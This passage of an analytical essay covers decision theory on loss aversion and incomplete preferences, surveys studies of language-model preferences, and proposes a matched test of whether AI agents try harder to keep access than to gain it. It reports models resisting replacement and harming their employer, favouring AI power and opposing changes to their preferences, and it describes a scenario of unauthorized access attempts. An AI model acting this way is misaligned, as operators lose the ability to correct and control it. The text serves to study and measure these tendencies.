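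Mandler's alternative is that people's preferences stay the same but are incomplete, so some pairs of options have no ranking. Mandler suggests in *Economics without Preferences* that such an agent may leave the status quo only when all its attitudes favour the change. For example, an agent might value both processors and storage but have no way to weigh one against the other. If it has 10 processors and 4 units of storage, it refuses to switch to 4 processors and 10 units, and if it has the second bundle, it refuses to switch to the first. It looks loss-averse even though losses play no part in how it chooses.

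A tester could try to distinguish a loss-averse agent from one with a gap in its preferences by offering a choice between two bundles when the agent has neither. A loss-averse agent would then be comparing two gains, and if it found them equally good, adding one unit of storage to either bundle would make it prefer that bundle. An agent with a gap in its preferences might still have no preference after the addition.

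The agent holds bundle A and could trade it for the other bundle, B. It prefers A to A minus one processor, but has no preference between B and either of these. If it swaps freely whenever it has no preference, a trader can offer it B for A, and then A minus one processor for B. The agent may accept both swaps and lose a processor. An agent that keeps what it has unless it prefers something else refuses the first swap and loses nothing.

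The agent's caution can make it miss a sure improvement. Suppose the trader offers to give it B in exchange for A, and then A plus one processor in exchange for B. The agent refuses to give up A, so it never gets the extra processor. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the agent knows it would keep B after the first trade, and it doesn't prefer B to A. Gustafsson wouldn't count this as exploitation. He argues that some clearly rational agents have to forgo a sure benefit when they face an infinite series of ever better offers, so forgoing one can't by itself show that an agent's preferences are irrational.

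He does have a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. The agent has A, and the trader makes up to four offers, each only if the agent declines the one before. The offers are, in order, to keep A for a small fee, to keep A for a larger fee, to swap A for B, and to swap A for B minus a fee.

At the final offer, the agent has no preference, so it might accept or decline. Declining B therefore risks ending with B minus a fee and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a careful agent would accept B. At the offer before that, it has no preference between B and A minus the larger fee, so it might take either. Declining to pay the small fee at the start therefore risks paying the larger one and can't lead to anything it prefers to A minus the small fee. So it pays the small fee, although it could have kept A without paying anything.

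The weak point is the claim that the agent might choose either option at the final offer. An agent that always keeps what it has knows that it would keep A, so it can safely decline every offer. Gustafsson replies that the agent should take precautions even if it is certain what it would do, because whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will do later. He may be right about rationality, but the trader still gets nothing from an agent that reliably keeps what it has, and that matters more for predicting what AI systems will do.

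An agent with incomplete preferences could also get the free processor. It could plan to accept both swaps, since that ends with a bundle it prefers to A, and follow the plan unless it comes to prefer stopping. At B, it doesn't prefer keeping B to swapping for A plus one processor, so it makes the swap. Gustafsson accepts that the agent can follow such a plan without acting against its preferences, but he sees nothing irrational about abandoning it.

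A critic might say that an agent of this kind settles every choice its preferences leave open when it chooses its plan, and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences. This matters if operators hope to make use of the gaps in its preferences. An agent with no preference between being shut down and staying on would have no reason to give up anything it values to prevent shutdown. But if it chose a single plan at the start, that plan might include preventing shutdown, and the agent would have no preference against carrying it out. Its safety would depend on how it chooses between plans that its preferences don't rank.

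The table lists the cases in which someone can exploit an agent that is, or appears to be, loss-averse. It assumes that the agent always prefers more power to less and that the trades involve no risk except in the row on separate gambles.

| How the agent chooses | Can someone exploit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counts each unit lost λ times, with λ above 1, one trade at a time | No | It refuses at least one trade in every round trip |
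| Has diminishing sensitivity to losses that outweighs its loss aversion, and looks only one trade ahead | Yes | It loses power in bulk and regains it in instalments |
| Has the same preferences but looks ahead, and can refuse every offer | No | It can always keep what it has |
| Looks ahead, but others can change its holdings and so its reference point | Yes | It pays to prevent a change in its own preferences |
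| Judges gambles separately, with an attitude to risk that varies | Yes | It avoids a risk in one choice and accepts the same risk on worse terms in another |
| Has incomplete preferences and swaps freely when it has no preference | Yes | It can swap A for B, then B for less than A |
| Has incomplete preferences and keeps what it has when it has no preference | No, but it can miss free improvements | It never makes the first swap |

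## Whether trained AI systems treat gains and losses of power alike

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) concludes that one argument for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be coherent fails in its usual form. AGI here means AI with roughly human cognitive abilities across the board. On this argument, an agent that others can exploit loses things it could have kept, so we might expect developers and competitors to weed such agents out. Advanced AI systems would then be coherent, and those that cared only about final states would treat gains and losses of power alike.

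### Whether training removes incoherence

The argument's two premises are that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility are open to money pumps, and that AGI will not be. The case for the second is that people will work enormously hard to make AGI competent. Engineers will improve the systems, companies will keep the ones that perform best, and AI will help to train its successors. Accepting a sure loss is a kind of incompetence, so this effort should remove it.

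Bales rejects the premise about money pumps because nobody has produced one that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent may pay a penny to avoid a bad outcome whether its chance is 10 percent or 0.01 percent. That may be unwise, but the agent avoids a risk in exchange for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss. This gap matters little here, since an agent can be loss-averse without violating continuity.

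Bales's doubts about whether AGI will avoid exploitation are more relevant. An exploitable agent loses nothing unless somebody knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and controls something it would trade for. Anyone trying to exploit an AI can also use lies, threats or better information, which work on coherent agents too. Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could put into improving its reasoning about, say, financial markets, and maximizing expected utility exactly over detailed descriptions of the world takes more computation than any system can manage. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, and that companies keep doing this despite fierce competition.

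An AGI that trains its own successor may not want the successor to be coherent either. Suppose the AGI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor has to lack one of these preferences. If it lacks the last one, it might spend resources to get A instead of C. The original AGI prefers C, so it would see this as spending resources on a worse result.

Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation will push AGI some way towards coherence, mostly in situations it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right, but the threat would do little to remove loss aversion, because a loss-averse agent that can refuse every offer rarely loses anything to a trader. It loses more by turning down good gambles. If it counts losses double, for example, it gives up half a unit on average each time it refuses an even chance of losing 10 or gaining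 11. Training that rewards average results would penalize those refusals even if nobody tried to exploit the agent. But if its training never included choices about its own access or survival, it might remain loss-averse about those.

Even a perfectly coherent AGI would be hard to predict unless we knew something about its utilities. Bales points out that an agent that trades in a circle can still count as coherent if we distinguish its outcomes finely enough, as Maurice did with his. So we have to test AI systems to find out whether they treat gains and losses of power alike.

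### How well one utility function fits

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose these numbers to match the answers as closely as possible. The probability that a language model prefers x to y is then

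Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The fit improved as models got larger, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples showed circular preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four axioms more directly and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering.

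Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairwise choices that had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Each model made 900 choices between questions to answer, and the more capable models had fewer circular preferences (correlation −0.67). The evidence was weaker for choices between pieces of professional work. Among the 13 models that did not strongly favour an option because of its position, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

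In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a single ranking with random noise can't explain such choices. They had seven models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. If a model follows a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item, and it chooses A over B and B over C more than half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and task failed this test. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, as if the model picked one of them at random for each answer.

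This test is stricter than Mazeika and colleagues' model, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then predicts that A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 84 percent and A beats C only 69 percent. These choices fail the test although they come from a single ranking. But the formula can't produce a circle like the one with the athlete, whatever the variances are, so such circles count against a single utility function. Circles were more common in some AI systems than in others. On the task with the runaway car, Chawla and colleagues needed only one ranking for Google's Gemma 4 31B but nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

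A measure of loss aversion also depends on how strongly a model prefers one thing to another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that the order of models' preferences was fairly stable, but that their strength was unstable, though only when a model was nearly indifferent. Tests of loss aversion look for the point of indifference, so their results may vary a lot between sets of questions.

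Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with prices. They described a traveller's tastes to six models and asked how much the traveller would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If the traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $400 for another, the second flight should be better by $100 when the fares are equal. When the models compared two offers directly, their answers were persistently inconsistent with the prices they had given separately. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, but they suggest that a gap between a model's buying and selling prices could come from the form of the questions alone.

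Consistent answers also don't show how hard a model would work for what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*) fitted rankings to seven models' choices and predicted about 94 percent of further choices correctly. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers simply urged a model to do its best, judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. So if a model says it would much rather keep its permissions than lose them, we still know little about what it would do to keep them.

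### Loss aversion, ownership and wording

Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to price the same items as a buyer and as a seller, using otherwise identical descriptions. The model asked less to sell an item than it would pay to buy it, whereas people usually ask more, as the students with mugs did. Other reasoning models showed similar results. Diminishing marginal utility can't explain this, because it makes sellers ask for more than they would pay. Tak and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be so helpful that the models name fair prices instead of looking after their own interests. If so, the prices might not reveal loss aversion even in a model that had it.

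They also offered Qwen3-4B gambles with an even chance of gaining one amount or losing another, and used the gambles it accepted to estimate λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. They found little sign of loss aversion. When prompted to take on a fearful state of mind, the model refused every gamble.

A model may be loss-averse only because it copies people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They first described an invented experiment in which people had either avoided coin-toss gambles or been eager to take them. They then offered the models six such gambles, each of which could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. The table shows the average λ over 100 sessions in each case.

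| What the prompt described | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people eager to gamble | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people eager to gamble | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Both models followed the human example, and sample size made no significant difference. The models also copied behaviour that was not evidence of people's preferences. In another study, Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people chose 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone would choose the larger amount, whichever currency it was in, but the models then tended to favour Tenits, though less so when it cost them money.

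A model that weighs gains and losses equally can score slightly above or below 1 because of how Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated λ. They divided the $6 gain by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest loss it accepted, then averaged the two results. Such a model is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning or losing $6. If it refuses that gamble but accepts a possible loss of $5, it scores 1.10, and if it accepts the $6 gamble but refuses a possible loss of $7, it scores 0.93. GPT-4o scored 1.09 when it saw no human data. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe this as a slight bias, but a model with no loss aversion could get the same score.

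They then gave the models summaries of real research on loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after a summary that reported strong loss aversion in people and 1.04 after one that reported hardly any. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. The invented experiment is better evidence of imitation. In it, a few sentences about other people nearly doubled λ in Qwen2.5-72B, so a test scenario could easily create the loss aversion it is supposed to detect.

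Wording alone can have a large effect too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models chose a safe option when the wording emphasized gains and when it emphasized losses, with about 120 runs for each. Without further information, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every run with gain wording but in 38 percent with loss wording. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 84 and 5 percent. Across the six models, the gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. When the models received four cards of further information, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66.

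A worse default or a higher cost can't explain these gaps if the models understood both wordings to describe the same outcomes. Diminishing sensitivity fits the gaps better than loss aversion, which has no effect on choices that don't mix gains with losses. The models may have copied the pattern from the many published accounts of people who behave this way.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested how wording about losses affects models' bids in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. Models underbid by an average of 2.67 with ordinary wording, 3.44 when the wording emphasized losses, and 3.40 when it described the payment as a deduction from money they already had. *Engineering Simplicity* calls this the opposite of what a naive use of loss aversion would predict. That prediction depends on what the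 bidder counts as a loss, since a bidder that especially dislikes paying would bid less, while one that especially dislikes losing the auction would bid more.

### Threats of shutdown and chances to gain power

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported experiments in which language models faced obstacles to their goals, such as being replaced. In one experiment, its model Claude controlled an email account with access to all of a fictional company's messages. According to the extracts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider that Anthropic tested were at least sometimes willing to harm the organization they worked for.

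Loss aversion is only one possible explanation for a model resisting replacement. A model that will be replaced if it does nothing may have good reason to take risks that it wouldn't take to gain something extra. If it has a task to finish, it may resist because it is following its instructions too single-mindedly. It may also be imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. To show loss aversion, an experiment would need a second version in which the model could gain the same position by the same means.

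Wang and colleagues describe a game by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) that would be easy to adapt to compare gains and losses. The player tries to earn points but is penalized, for example by being shut down, if it earns the maximum. A player that stops short of the maximum seems to value staying on more than the last few points. In a matching version, the player would already be due for shutdown after the game and could give up the same number of points to stay on. In both versions, it would choose between the maximum with shutdown and fewer points without it. A player that cared only about final states would therefore make the same choice both times. One that counted shutdown as a loss only when it expected to stay on might give up the points in the original game but not in the matching one.

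Mazeika and colleagues scored many of their 500 outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Small and large models tended about equally strongly to favour outcomes that gave AIs power without coercion. Most of the larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power. In a separate test, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to reversals of their strongest preferences.

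Together, these results don't show that large models care more about keeping what they have than about gaining power. The two tests used different outcomes and different scales, and an agent may want to preserve its current goals even if it isn't loss averse. A fairer comparison would add new outcomes to the list. For example, the outcome in which AIs gain the right to own property could be paired with one in which they already have that right and keep it.

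### A test with matched final states

To isolate loss aversion, a tester should change only the level of access the agent starts with. Suppose an AI agent works with a database in a sealed test environment. In one version, it starts with read permission only. In the other, it starts with read and write permission, but the write permission is about to expire. In both versions, the tester tells the agent that its operators want it to finish with read permission only.

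In both versions, the agent can make the same unauthorized attempt to finish with full access. The attempt takes the same number of steps, leaves the same record and has the same stated probability of failure. If it fails, the agent loses all access. If the agent does nothing, it finishes with read access. The final access level lasts equally long, and the agent gets the same task and the same description of what full access would allow.

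The tester then varies the chance of failure to find where the agent stops trying. An agent that cares only about final states should stop at the same point in both versions. The earlier agent with a moving kink stopped trying to gain power at a 38 percent chance of failure, and stopped trying to keep it at 56 percent. If that agent valued full access, read access and no access as much as 9, 4 and 0 units of power, then at a 45 percent chance of failure it would try to keep full access but not to gain it.

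Real models give different answers on different runs, so the tester needs to run each version many times. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between trying in 40 percent of runs and trying in 60 percent takes about 100 runs of each version. Detecting a difference between 45 and 55 percent takes nearly 400 runs of each version.

The table shows how to check each explanation for a difference between keeping and gaining access.

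| Possible explanation | What the tester does | What should happen if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Worse default | Makes doing nothing lead to the same access in both versions | The difference disappears |
| Different cost or risk of detection | Uses the same action, record and chance of failure | The difference disappears |
| Imitation of human text | Keeps the starting level fixed but changes the wording, or adds reports of how people behaved | The agent's choices change with the text |
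| Obedience to the task | Replaces the task with one that doesn't need full access | The difference shrinks or disappears |
| Loss aversion | Changes only the starting level, and repeats the test with several wordings and tasks | The difference remains |

A model might learn from human text to give losses more weight and then do so reliably, so imitation and loss aversion can both be present. Whether the behaviour is stable matters more to operators than where it came from. If the loss-aversion coefficient λ changes whenever the prompt mentions other people's choices, a result from one scenario will be of little use for predicting behaviour in the next.

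None of the experiments described here carried out this test. Tak and colleagues came closest by changing only who owned an item, but they asked about goods instead of access. Their buying and selling prices also come from comparisons between different pairs of final states.

It is hard to change an agent's starting level of access without changing anything else. An agent that has used full access for a while knows more about what the access is worth and may have work in progress that depends on it. An agent that has to choose before using the access may not yet count it as its own. A tester could run the experiment both with and without a period of use before the choice. In the version with a period of use, the tester could give the agents with full and limited access the same information and leave neither with unfinished work.

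A well-behaved model may also refuse to make an unauthorized attempt from either starting level. That would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show whether the model was loss-averse. The tester could then let the model trade points from its task score for full access, and compare the most points it will give up to gain access with the most it will give up to keep it.
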